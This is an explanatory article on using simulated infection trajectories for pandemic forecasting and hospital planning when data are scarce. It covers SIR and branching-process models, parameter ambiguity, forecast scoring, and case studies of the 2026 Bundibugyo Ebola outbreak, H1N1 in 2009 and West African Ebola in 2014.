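# Synthetic infection scenarios for pandemic forecasting and hospital planning when data are scarce

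## Infection trajectories, scenarios and forecasts: the terms and the data problem

An infection trajectory is the course of infections over time in one outbreak. Surveillance captures only part of a real trajectory, but a computer model can generate thousands of simulated, or synthetic, ones from stated assumptions about the pathogen, the population and the response. Epidemiologists use synthetic trajectories to forecast epidemics and to help hospitals prepare for surges. These trajectories are most needed early in an epidemic, when there are too few records of cases, admissions and deaths to show where it is heading.

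An official at that stage has to decide how many beds to open without a reliable count of the sick. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, on 15 May 2026. A month later, Kate White, an emergency medical coordinator for Médecins Sans Frontières, said that "no one knows the true scale" (Xinhua, *One month into DR Congo Ebola outbreak, response strained by rising cases*, 2026). About 400 treatment beds were available by then (allAfrica, *Ebola in DR Congo*, 2026). In September, an officer of the World Health Organization (WHO) said that about 3,000 beds were needed and nearly 1,400 were in place (Boechat, *DRC Requires 1,600 Additional Beds as Ebola Cases Reach 6,686*, 2026). Beds and trained staff take months to assemble, so having 3,000 beds ready by September would have meant starting when the counts were least reliable.

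### Scenarios, projections, forecasts and nowcasts

A scenario is a stated set of assumptions about the future, such as the vaccine coverage a country will reach or the arrival of a new variant. A projection is a model's estimate of what will happen if a scenario's assumptions hold. A forecast is an unconditional statement, usually with probabilities, of what will happen. Forecasters also make assumptions, for instance about behaviour or policy. As Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, forecasters include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the probabilities they state, while scenario modellers hold some of the assumptions fixed and usually don't say how likely those are. A nowcast estimates current counts, correcting for reports still to come.

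Usage varies. At a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserved "projection" for an extrapolation in which present conditions stay constant, and used "scenario" for one in which they change. In the broader usage, a scenario can also assume constant conditions.

The Bundibugyo epidemic shows why the distinction between projections and forecasts matters. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated the epidemic's course for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One set of simulations assumed that 50 people had died by 24 May and that health workers would isolate 20% of patients with symptoms from then on. Under those conditions, 65% of the simulations reached 20,000 cases by 22 August. Each simulated curve is a projection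 of one course the epidemic might take if the conditions hold. Announcing a 65% chance of 20,000 cases without those conditions would be a forecast, and a poorly founded one, because nobody has said how likely 20% isolation is. Jason Asher, who directs the CDC's forecasting centre, warned reporters against this reading in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026): "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool."

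Runge and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios becomes a forecast if it spans the main uncertainties and someone attaches a probability to each scenario. In the simulations that assumed 50 deaths, the share reaching 20,000 cases fell from 65% to 17% with half of patients isolated, and to 1% with 70% isolated. Suppose an analyst gave those three isolation levels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The forecast chance of reaching 20,000 cases would then be 0.5 × 65% + 0.3 × 17% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 38%. The probabilities in this example are invented, and choosing them is the hard part in practice.

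Checking a projection afterwards is also harder than checking a forecast. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 5,794 confirmed cases as of 26 August. That figure alone does not show that the model was wrong, because isolation may have been well above 20%, the assumed death toll may have been wrong, and laboratories may have missed many cases. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) distinguish between assumptions that fail to match events and a model that poorly represents what follows from those assumptions. They also note that forecasts are usually reliable for a few generations of transmission at best, which is one reason planners use scenarios for longer periods.

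### How models generate trajectories

The oldest and simplest generator is the susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model. It is a compartmental model, meaning that it moves people between states. In a population of N people, S are susceptible, I are infectious and R have recovered and are immune:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

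The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the daily rate at which infectious people recover, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when there is no immunity or control. The effective reproduction number, Re, is the same average under current conditions. It falls as people become immune or reduce their contacts, and infections decline once it drops below 1. Modellers add compartments for some diseases, such as one for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on.

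For given rates and starting numbers, the SIR equations yield exactly one curve. A branching process instead builds the outbreak person by person. Mooring and colleagues started each simulated outbreak with a single infected person. Their program drew a random number of people for that person to infect and a date for each infection, then repeated this for every new case until a generation infected nobody or deaths reached 5,000. Such a process has no built-in limit on outbreak size, and they left out the immunity that builds up as people recover. They judged this omission harmless over three months but thought it could produce unrealistically large outbreaks over longer periods.

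An agent-based model simulates individual people, each with attributes such as an age, a household and a school or workplace. At each time step, the program determines who meets whom and whether each contact passes the infection on. If a susceptible person meets four infectious people in a day, with a 5% chance of transmission from each, they avoid infection with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. Adding up the new infections gives one trajectory, and a second run with different random numbers gives another. Modellers can directly simulate closing schools or vaccinating one age group. But the model needs many assumptions about contacts and behaviour, few of which anyone can check in the first weeks of an outbreak.

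Random variation matters most when cases are few. An infection with R0 above 1 always takes off in the SIR equations, but in a branching process it may die out by chance, and how often depends on how unevenly people transmit. CDC's *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) uses a negative binomial distribution for the number of people each case infects. A low value of the distribution's parameter k means that a small minority of cases cause most of the infections, a pattern known as superspreading. With R0 at 2.5 and k at 0.5, about 41% of cases infect nobody, and 56% of outbreaks that begin with one person go extinct. With a Poisson distribution of the same average, in which cases differ only by chance, those figures would be 8% and 11%. In outbreaks that survive, early chance events also shift the whole curve earlier or later. Once thousands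 of people are infectious, these chance effects average out, and the main uncertainty is about the rates themselves. Modellers represent that uncertainty by drawing new rates for each run.

If modellers keep only a weekly summary of the individual trajectories, they also lose important information about peaks, which hospitals need because that is when beds run out. For example, three simulated epidemics might peak at 100 admissions in weeks 4, 6 and 8 respectively, with almost no admissions in other weeks. The median across the three would be close to zero in every week. Sherratt and colleagues found the same problem in real COVID-19 projections. They could read the size and timing of peaks, and totals over a year, from 5,920 separate trajectories, but could not recover them meaningfully from weekly percentiles.

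### Incomplete, delayed and noisy counts

Models need data to start from, and early outbreak data have three faults.

Counts leave out the infections that surveillance misses. The share it detects and reports, called ascertainment, is usually unknown in the first weeks. The DRC's public health institute had recorded 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths as of 24 May 2026, so Mooring and colleagues ran their model three times, for 50, 100 and 200 deaths.

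Case counts also lag infections by days or weeks, because a patient has to fall ill, seek care, give a sample and wait for a result. According to a WHO bulletin of 29 May 2026, laboratories had analysed 648 of the 774 samples collected in the DRC, and newly reported cases might come from the backlog instead of from recent infections. Clearing a backlog can make an outbreak appear to grow faster than it is. *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), from WHO's Africa office, put confirmed cases at 105 on 24 May, up from 33 in the report dated 18 May, and urged caution because of late testing. Taken at face value, that rise implies a doubling time of under four days. Two weeks later the total was 515, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) attributed part of the increase to laboratories working through old samples.

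Noise is the scatter that remains when ascertainment and delay are constant. If a district is expected to report an average of 25 cases a day, chance alone will make the daily count vary from about 15 to 35. Weekend closures and mistaken diagnoses add to the scatter. Early Ebola resembles malaria, for example, and in late May health authorities in the DRC were still reclassifying every suspected case.

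### Why early growth leaves the outcome open

Even perfect counts from the start of an outbreak would not determine β and γ separately. Almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second SIR equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − γ, and many pairs of β and γ give the same growth rate. The three pairs below all give growth of 0.1 a day, which means infections double about every seven days.

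| Transmission rate β, per day | Recovery rate γ, per day | Infectious period | R0 | New infections on the worst day | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 days | 1.2 | 0.7% of the population | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 days | 1.5 | 1.3% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 days | 2.0 | 1.8% | 80% |

The last column comes from the SIR equations themselves. Dividing the first by the third gives dS/dR = −R0 × S/N, so the susceptible share shrinks exponentially as recoveries accumulate. When the epidemic is over, the share z who have had the infection satisfies

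$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

In a city of a million where 1% of infected people need hospital care (the infection-hospitalisation ratio), the three epidemics would lead to roughly 3,100, 5,800 and 8,000 admissions, even though their curves would be indistinguishable for the first weeks.

The three epidemics would also respond differently to control measures. If distancing cut transmission by 20%, the reproduction numbers would drop to 0.96, 1.2 and 1.6, so the first epidemic would shrink and the other two would keep growing. A modeller who has matched the early curve perfectly may therefore be quite wrong about the effect of an intervention.

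Not knowing what share of infections is reported (the ascertainment rate) adds another ambiguity. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that reported cases grow at the same rate as infections whenever that share is constant, so early growth doesn't reveal the share. One hundred reported infections could mean 200 actual infections or 1,000. At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the smaller epidemic would take about 16 days to reach the size of the larger one.

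Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much analysts using the SIR model can learn about an outbreak, and when. They simulated an outbreak with known rates, produced noisy daily observations of the number of infectious people, and calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity became, on average, once an analyst had seen the data. After five days, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than before. The size and timing of the peak were also comparatively easy to estimate, and their true values had become more than 20 times more probable by the time the outbreak peaked. R0 and the final size of the outbreak stayed poorly determined, nearly as poorly as the separate rates behind them. Slow or mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn from than severe ones.

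This is encouraging for forecasts a week or two ahead, which depend mostly on growth. It is less encouraging for hospitals, because if they can't be confident about the peak until it arrives, it is too late to build capacity. The test was also easy, because Case and colleagues added little noise and assumed that the analyst already knew the detection rate and the initial number of infectious people.

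With more noise, even a long record may not determine R0. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a city of 10 million with a true R0 of 3, using rates that roughly matched New York's in early 2020. They added random error to the daily infections and fitted the model to the result, 1,000 times over. Estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, although the data extended to around the peak. The fitted rates lay along a line on which β and γ rise together, as in the three pairs above. This pattern is a more general finding than the width of the R0 range, which depends on the illustrative noise level used.

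Resolving the ambiguity between the three pairs requires information from outside the case curve. In the SIR model, R0 equals 1 plus the product of the growth rate and the infectious period, so a good estimate of the infectious period, from contact tracing or earlier outbreaks, is enough to choose between them. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, used simulated epidemics to test the value of extra data. Estimates of the recovery rate improved substantially when they added counts of infectious and recovered people to the counts of new cases. They also caution that a narrow uncertainty range may not contain the true value as often as it should. An analyst who fixes the infectious period at the wrong value will get a precise-looking but wrong estimate of R0.

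### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure of a forecast's quality is absolute error, the distance between the central prediction and the outcome. If a forecast predicts 100 occupied beds and 150 are occupied, the absolute error is 50. This measure does not reflect whether the forecaster reported any uncertainty.

Forecasters publish ranges with stated probabilities, and an 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Interval coverage measures how often it does. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, computes coverage as the proportion of locations where the interval includes the actual value on a given date. If the 80% intervals contain only 50 outcomes in 100, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. It is not enough by itself, since a forecaster can achieve high coverage with intervals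 too wide to be useful.

The weighted interval score combines both concerns, and lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it in two steps. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\,0)$$

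With K such intervals and a median prediction m, the weighted interval score is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose two forecasters both predict a median of 100 occupied beds, but the first gives an 80% interval (α = 0.2) of 60 to 160 and the second gives 90 to 110. If 150 beds fill, the first forecaster's interval score is the interval's width, 100. The second's is the width, 20, plus a penalty of 10 × 40 for missing by 40 beds, which makes 420. With one interval each, the weighted interval scores are (25 + 10)/1.5 ≈ 23.3 and (25 + 42)/1.5 ≈ 44.7.

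| 80% interval | Beds actually filled | Absolute error | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 160 | 105 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 90 to 110 | 105 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 60 to 160 | 150 | 50 | 23.3 |
| 90 to 110 | 150 | 50 | 44.7 |

The more confident forecaster scores better when the outcome is close to the prediction and much worse when it is not, while absolute error gives both forecasters the same score. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, applied the same formula to a median and 11 intervals.

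The weighted interval score is in the units of the data, here beds, so large places and large waves dominate an average unless analysts rescale the numbers. It also penalizes a forecast 50 beds too low as much as one 50 beds too high, although the two errors have different consequences for a hospital. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which 190 beds are needed. One forecast gave a 5% chance of needing more than 118 beds, and another gave the same chance of needing more than 128. The second earned the better (lower) score, 87.8 against 103.9, because it came closer, but a hospital that prepared for either figure would have been more than 60 beds short. Bracher and colleagues accept that the choice of score should depend on the consequences of different errors.

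### Three uses, three tests

Simulated trajectories serve three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

When scenarios are used to explore conditions, the useful output is the contrast between them, such as the drop from 65% to 1% in the chance of 20,000 Ebola cases as isolation rises from 20% to 70%. This contrast can be sound even if every projected total is too high, but it would be undermined if other plausible assumptions changed the ranking of the options. To check for this, Runge and colleagues recommend scenario designs that vary an intervention and an uncertainty together. Scores were designed for forecasting. A fair test compares many forecasts, across dates and places, with a simple baseline such as a continuation of last week's numbers, because a single outbreak with a single outcome is not enough to distinguish skill from luck.

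A hospital stress test runs severe but possible trajectories through a model of beds and staff to find where capacity fails. The trajectories don't have to be likely, so the test isn't a failure if the surge never comes. The test fails if the real epidemic rises faster or lasts longer than any trajectory the planners tried, or if their model of beds and staff is wrong. It can also fail if planners test only extreme trajectories and then keep beds empty that other patients need.

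## H1N1 influenza, 2009: planning before severity was known

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico, and governments elsewhere had to prepare for it before anyone knew how often it killed. The first reports were frightening, with 59 deaths in Mexico City alone, according to the *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of Britain's response, describes how signs of a severe illness with a high fatality rate shaped the country's first measures.

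Those signs were misleading because deaths are much easier to notice than mild infections. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness or no symptoms, and few of them were counted as cases, which raised the case fatality ratio (deaths divided by cases). By summer, just over 0.4% of laboratory-confirmed patients worldwide had died. *Swine Flu*, a British scientific briefing, warned that even this figure was probably too high for the same reason.

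Britain's early cases looked milder. Mclean and Pebody describe the first few hundred in *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 influenza in the UK*. Nobody died, 14 people went to hospital and three of those needed a ventilator. But seeing no deaths among 300 patients rules out only fatality ratios above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If 30% of Britain's 62 million people fell ill, a ratio of 1% would mean 186,000 deaths.

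### The American scenario

PCAST published its planning scenario in August, before the expected autumn wave. In the scenario, cases start rising in the first week of September, grow tenfold every 10 to 12 days and peak around 15 October. By the end of the year, 30–50% of Americans have caught the virus. The main vaccine supply arrives at about the peak, too late to slow the epidemic much.

The CDC later estimated what had happened between April 2009 and April 2010.

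| | PCAST scenario | CDC's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 60–120 million | 61 million |
| Hospital admissions | 0.9–1.8 million | 274,000 |
| Deaths | 30,000–90,000 | 12,500 |
| Admissions per 1,000 people with symptoms | 15 | 4.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people with symptoms | 50–75 | 21 |

The CDC's figures include the spring wave, but that was small by comparison. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009) estimated it at 1.8 to 5.7 million cases in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*. So the number of people who fell ill was near the bottom of PCAST's range, and most of the error was in the assumed severity. Admissions per illness were less than a third of what the scenario assumed. PCAST's first alternative did describe a milder epidemic, in which surveillance had missed many mild cases in the spring and so made the virus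 look worse than it was, but PCAST gave no numbers for it.

Intensive care was the important part of the scenario for hospitals. PCAST assumed that 150,000 to 300,000 patients would need it, and that at the peak they would occupy 10 to 25 beds per 100,000 people. The United States had 20 such beds per 100,000, with about 80% normally in use. That left four free, less than half of what even the low end of the range required. Dividing the low end by three, roughly the error in severity, gives about three beds, which is just within the spare capacity. Whether the country faced a national shortage of intensive care beds therefore depended on severity, which PCAST knew least about.

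### Britain's shrinking worst case

British planners worked with a "reasonable worst case", a set of pessimistic assumptions for organisations to prepare for. In the version used before the pandemic, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or about 750,000 deaths. Up to 4% of patients would need hospital care, according to a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The government revised the scenario three times in 2009.

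| Date of assumptions | Share of population falling ill | Share of ill people admitted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 50% | 4% | 750,000 |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | above 1% | 65,000 |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 1% | about 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | about 0.5% | 1,000 more |

The July figure came from a grid of possible illness rates and fatality ratios, which Walsh (2009) set out for BBC readers in *Time for concern, not panic*. With a fatality ratio of 0.1%, there would be 3,100 deaths if 5% of people fell ill, 6,200 if 10% did and 19,000 if 30% did. A total of 65,000 would require 30% of people to fall ill and a fatality ratio of about 0.35%. The range was twentyfold, and the country had recorded only 10 deaths by 6 July.

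Ian Dalton, the national director for NHS flu resilience, told health staff that the September revision left the share of people falling ill at 30% but cut the fatality ratio to 0.1%. By October, planners had data from the first British wave and the southern hemisphere's winter. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009) lowered the worst case to 12% of people falling ill over the rest of the season, with up to 35,000 hospital admissions and 5,300 patients in critical care.

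Britain had recorded 457 deaths by 18 March 2010, up from 137 on 29 October 2009. About 320 people therefore died after the last revision, roughly a third of the worst case in that revision. The July worst case was more than 140 times the final toll. The worst cases were upper limits, so a lower death toll does not make them wrong, but the size of the reductions shows how little the July figure reflected knowledge of this virus.

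### The missing denominator

Two epidemics of very different severity can produce identical records. Suppose that in one, surveillance reports 10% of infections and 0.2% of infected people go to hospital, while in the other it reports 50% of infections and 1% of infected people go to hospital. If hospitals record every admission, admissions are 2% of reported cases in both, so an official who sees 1,000 reported cases and 20 admissions can't tell which epidemic this is. Yet if half of a city of a million people eventually catch the virus, the first epidemic sends 1,000 of them to hospital and the second sends 5,000.

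More reports of the same kind do not help, because the ratio stays at 2%. A change in testing also shifts the ratio, even if the virus stays the same. In Milwaukee, hospital patients made up about 3% of confirmed cases until 20 May 2009 and 6–8% in the following weeks. Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009), in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, attribute the increase to the city testing fewer people with mild symptoms.

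An early fatality ratio can also be too low, because patients take time to die and doctors miss some influenza deaths. Which error is larger depends on the surveillance system, so a planner can't assume that early fatality figures are always exaggerated.

### Building a severity estimate from fragments

No American city had good counts at every level of severity, so Presanis and colleagues joined data from several places. They treated severity as a pyramid, with everyone who had symptoms (S) at the base, then those who sought medical attention (M), those in hospital (H) and those who died (D). Each step up needs only one ratio, and different places could supply different ratios:

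- CDC surveys suggested that 42–58% of people with flu-like symptoms sought care.
- Milwaukee had tested widely early on, and 25 of its 788 medically attended cases up to 20 May had gone to hospital.
- New York had concentrated on severe cases. It counted 996 hospital patients and 53 deaths, nine of them outside hospital.

Writing c for each ratio, the chance that a person with symptoms dies is

$$c_{D|S} = c_{M|S}\left(c_{H|M}\, c_{D|H} + c_{D|M}\right)$$

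where the last term covers deaths outside hospital.

The raw counts were incomplete by different amounts at each level, so Presanis and colleagues treated each observed count as a random sample of the true number, with its own probability of detection. They assumed that a patient who saw a doctor had a 20–35% chance of appearing in the records, compared with about 90% for a death. Some of these ranges came from field investigations and others were judgements. Their program sampled combinations of true counts and detection probabilities, favouring those that fitted both the assumed ranges and the observed data. This method, called Bayesian evidence synthesis, produces a range of plausible severities.

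The central estimates were that 51.5% of people with symptoms sought care, 2.9% of those who sought care went to hospital and 2.7% of hospital patients died. Multiplying these rates implies that 0.040% of people with symptoms died in hospital, and deaths outside hospital add about 0.010%. The fatality ratio from the full calculation was 0.048%, and it would have been 0.081% without the corrections for detection.

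A second estimate took the base of the severity pyramid from a telephone survey in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness. The survey implied far more cases, and so a much milder virus.

| Share of people with symptoms | Using care-seeking surveys (95% interval) | Using the telephone survey (95% interval) | Ratio from CDC's later national totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 1.44% (0.83–2.64%) | 0.16% (0.12–0.26%) | 0.45% |
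| Died | 0.048% (0.026–0.096%) | 0.007% (0.005–0.009%) | 0.021% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of seven to nine, and their intervals do not overlap. Presanis and colleagues suspected that the telephone survey overcounted, because about a fifth of New Yorkers had reported such symptoms in earlier surveys, when little influenza was circulating. They concluded that the true value probably lay between the two estimates. The later national ratios do fall between them, but outside all four intervals. This comparison is rough because the estimates came from two cities in spring, while the national ratios cover the whole country over a year. Still, it suggests that each interval included the uncertainty within one choice of denominator but not the larger uncertainty about which denominator to use, so a hospital planner given only one of the estimates would have been too confident.

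### What blood tests added

Antibodies usually remain in the blood after an infection, even one without symptoms, so comparing blood samples from before and after a wave gives an estimate of total infections that does not depend on who sought care. The Health Protection Agency (2010), in evidence to Hine's review, described such surveys in England around the first wave. Preliminary results arrived only around early September, according to the Chief Medical Officer's Statistical Legacy Group (2010), which reviewed Britain's pandemic data. At about the same time, data from the southern hemisphere's winter first allowed more reliable estimates of severity.

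Even after the pandemic, estimates of how many people had been infected varied. *Estimating the burden of A(H1N1)pdm09 influenza in Finland during two seasons* compares several of them. In one analysis, an estimated 11% of Britain's population was infected over two waves, while a model of London that included blood-test data gave 19%. Dutch surveys gave 7.6%, and a pooled analysis of surveys in 11 countries gave more than 20%. Children had the highest rates, from 30% to 52% in the British and Dutch estimates.

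An infection rate of 11% would mean about 6.8 million infections in Britain. Williams (2010), reporting on Hine's review, put the number of people who fell ill at 800,000, so there may have been eight infections for every illness in the official estimate. The same British analysis found that 0.19% of infected people went to hospital, which implies about 13,000 admissions over the two waves. The October worst case was 35,000 admissions in the second wave alone.

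Some blood samples taken before the pandemic already contained antibodies that reacted to the new virus. These antibodies were more common with age, especially among people born before 1950. Older people were therefore less likely to catch the virus, but those who did were more likely to die. Donaldson, Rutter and Ellis (2009), in *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza*, estimated 980 deaths per 100,000 cases in England among people aged 65 and over, 11 among children aged 5 to 14, and 26 across all ages. Applying one fatality ratio to everyone would therefore give the wrong number of deaths if the mix of ages among cases changed between waves.

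Hidden immunity also affects projections of an epidemic's size. Early growth depends on Re, so epidemics with the same Re but different levels of prior immunity look the same at first, and only blood tests distinguish them. If Re is 1.4 and nobody is immune, the final-size equation gives 51% of the population infected. If 30% are immune at the start and Re is still 1.4, 51% of the remaining 70% are infected, or 36% of everyone.

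### Real-time modelling in England

Ministers wanted forecasts from the beginning. On 27 April, officials warned the government's emergency committee that modelling capability would be low because data were scarce, but requests for forecasts continued. A modelling group, SPI-M-O, reported to SAGE, the committee of scientists advising ministers.

The modellers relied mainly on counts of people seeking care or advice for flu-like illness. The Health Protection Agency tested samples from some of these patients and used the share containing the pandemic virus to estimate new cases. Its modellers combined such sources in transmission models, tracked the reproduction number as data came in, and used scenarios where important data were missing.

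The Statistical Legacy Group explains that in the first wave, modellers could estimate how fast the epidemic was changing but not how many people had caught the virus, because a small, unknown proportion of infected people contacted health services. This made it difficult to predict the peak or project admissions and deaths. New cases in England reached over 100,000 a week in late July, then fell quickly as schools closed for the summer. A modeller who attributed that fall to a shortage of susceptible people would have underestimated the autumn wave.

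According to Hine, the modelling from the end of the first wave onward gave "very accurate figures" for the second. SPI-M-O updated its forecasts frequently as new information arrived. Hine's assessment is encouraging, but it is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement of forecast accuracy, and the government never used the forecasts publicly. In the October guidance, modellers expected a peak between the end of October and mid-November. This is consistent with the Health Protection Agency's dating of the second wave from early September to early December, but falling within a three-month wave is a weak test of the forecast.

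Hine concluded that ministers had expected too much of modelling early on, and that time spent discussing it might have been better used on other matters. The review recommended exploring population blood surveys to measure severity sooner. Measuring severity required knowing how many people had been infected, and more elaborate transmission models would not have supplied that number.

### Were the worst cases mistaken for predictions?

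PCAST labelled its scenario "a possibility, not a prediction", but *Diligence on H1N1* (2009), the White House post announcing the report, said that PCAST had "laid out predictions as best it could". A trade magazine ran the headline *President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths*. In Britain, Hine found that the public had come to think the government was predicting 65,000 deaths, although the chief medical officer had taken care to say it was not. The Statistical Legacy Group reported that people often mistook planning assumptions for predictions despite repeated warnings.

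Part of the problem was the word "reasonable", which suggests that the worst case is fairly likely. Hine's interviewees generally agreed that the term was unhelpful, and later planning guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), accepted that the public had not understood the term well. Some interviewees objected more fundamentally that choosing the most pessimistic value for every quantity produces a combination too unlikely to be a good basis for planning.

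A government risk assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), found no known association between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe it is, so a new virus could be both highly transmissible and dangerous. It added that pandemics much worse than the official worst case were possible. This is a good reason to keep considering the severe case, but it does not answer the objection about probability. If high spread and high severity each have a 1 in 10 chance and are unrelated, both occur together 1 time in 100. Planners may well want to prepare for a 1 in 100 event, but they should know that its probability is that low.

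Mark Fielder, a microbiologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the independent review into the response*, defended Britain's strong reaction as necessary because the country had little idea how serious the infection might be. Even a mild pandemic put pressure on intensive care. British admissions to critical care quadrupled in the four weeks before the October guidance, and Presanis and colleagues mention reports of overwhelmed units in the southern hemisphere. The Department of Health argued in its evidence to the review, *Independent Review of the Swine Flu Response*, that preparing for a worse surge had strengthened the health service and already helped it through winter pressures.

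The defence is a convincing argument for testing hospitals against severe trajectories, but a much weaker one for planning around a single trajectory or giving the public one number instead of the whole range. Several contributors told Hine that Britain found it hard to move from a plan for a severe pandemic to a more proportionate response, and some thought containment measures had stayed in place too long. The Department of Health accepted that future plans should also cover milder events.

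PCAST drew a similar lesson from 1976, when the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread beyond one army base. In its view, the main error was to combine making the vaccine and immunising everyone in a single decision, with no plan to reconsider as evidence arrived. In 2009 PCAST recommended that the health department define in advance what evidence would trigger a change of plan. In Britain, ministers agreed on 17 June, with severity still unknown, to order enough vaccine for the whole population, but asked officials to secure as much flexibility as they could in the contracts.

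## Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2015: projections far above the outcome

The danger of Ebola was clear, unlike that of the new influenza virus in 2009, but planners did not know how many people in West Africa would catch it. The epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. People catch Ebola through contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill or has died of it, so nursing a relative at home and washing a body for burial carry a high risk. The largest earlier outbreak, in Uganda in 2000–2001, had 425 cases. *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014) reports 4,507 confirmed and probable cases in the region by 14 September 2014, and a death rate of about 71% among patients with a known outcome.

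Hospitals were already full. Patients stayed 6.4 days on average, so the number of beds needed was roughly the number of new cases each week. In the week to 14 September, the three countries had 995 new cases, including suspected cases, and about 610 beds.

### WHO's projection for early November

The WHO team estimated Re in each country from case counts and the serial interval, which is the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of a person they infect. This interval averaged 15.3 days. The team then simulated the epidemic forward using the average Re for 28 July to 7 September, allowing for chance and for uncertainty in the estimate. They assumed that control measures would not change.

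The table sets the projection beside the final counts in *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*.

| Country | Doubling time in early growth | Doubling time, 21 July–31 August | Projected cases by 2 November | Reported cases by the end of the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 17.5 days | 15.7 days | 5,740 | 3,811 |
| Liberia | 15.8 days | 23.6 days | 9,890 | 10,675 |
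| Sierra Leone | 12.8 days | 30.2 days | 5,000 | 14,124 |

WHO's projections add up to 20,630 cases. On 21 November, nearly three weeks after the target date, Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) put the count at about 13,200 in *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*. Their count included suspected cases, which WHO's projections left out. The projected total, made seven weeks ahead, was therefore more than 50% too high. Guinea had still not reached its projected November figure when the epidemic ended. Sierra Leone, where WHO projected the fewest cases, ended with the most.

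### How the CDC's model worked

The CDC's projection, also from September 2014, extended much further ahead. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues built EbolaResponse, a spreadsheet model for Liberia and Sierra Leone, and described it in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In the model, each infected person incubates the virus for about six days and is then infectious for six more, including any time before a traditional burial. How many people they infect depends on where they spend those six infectious days.

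| Where the patient is | People infected per day | People infected in six days | Share of patients, August 2014 | Share in the Liberian control scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community setting with reduced risk and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |

Weighting the infections by the August shares gives the reproduction number:

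$$R_e = 0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.08 \times 0.18 + 0.82 \times 1.8 \approx 1.5$$

This is close to WHO's estimate of 1.51 for Liberia. With the shares in the last column, where 70% of patients are in one of the two safer settings, Re falls to about 0.65 and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had been growing. Meltzer and colleagues called 70% necessary for ending the epidemic, but by their own numbers Re falls below 1 once slightly under half of patients are isolated, and reaching 70% makes the decline fast. Isolation was also the main control measure in the CDC's 2026 scenarios for Bundibugyo virus.

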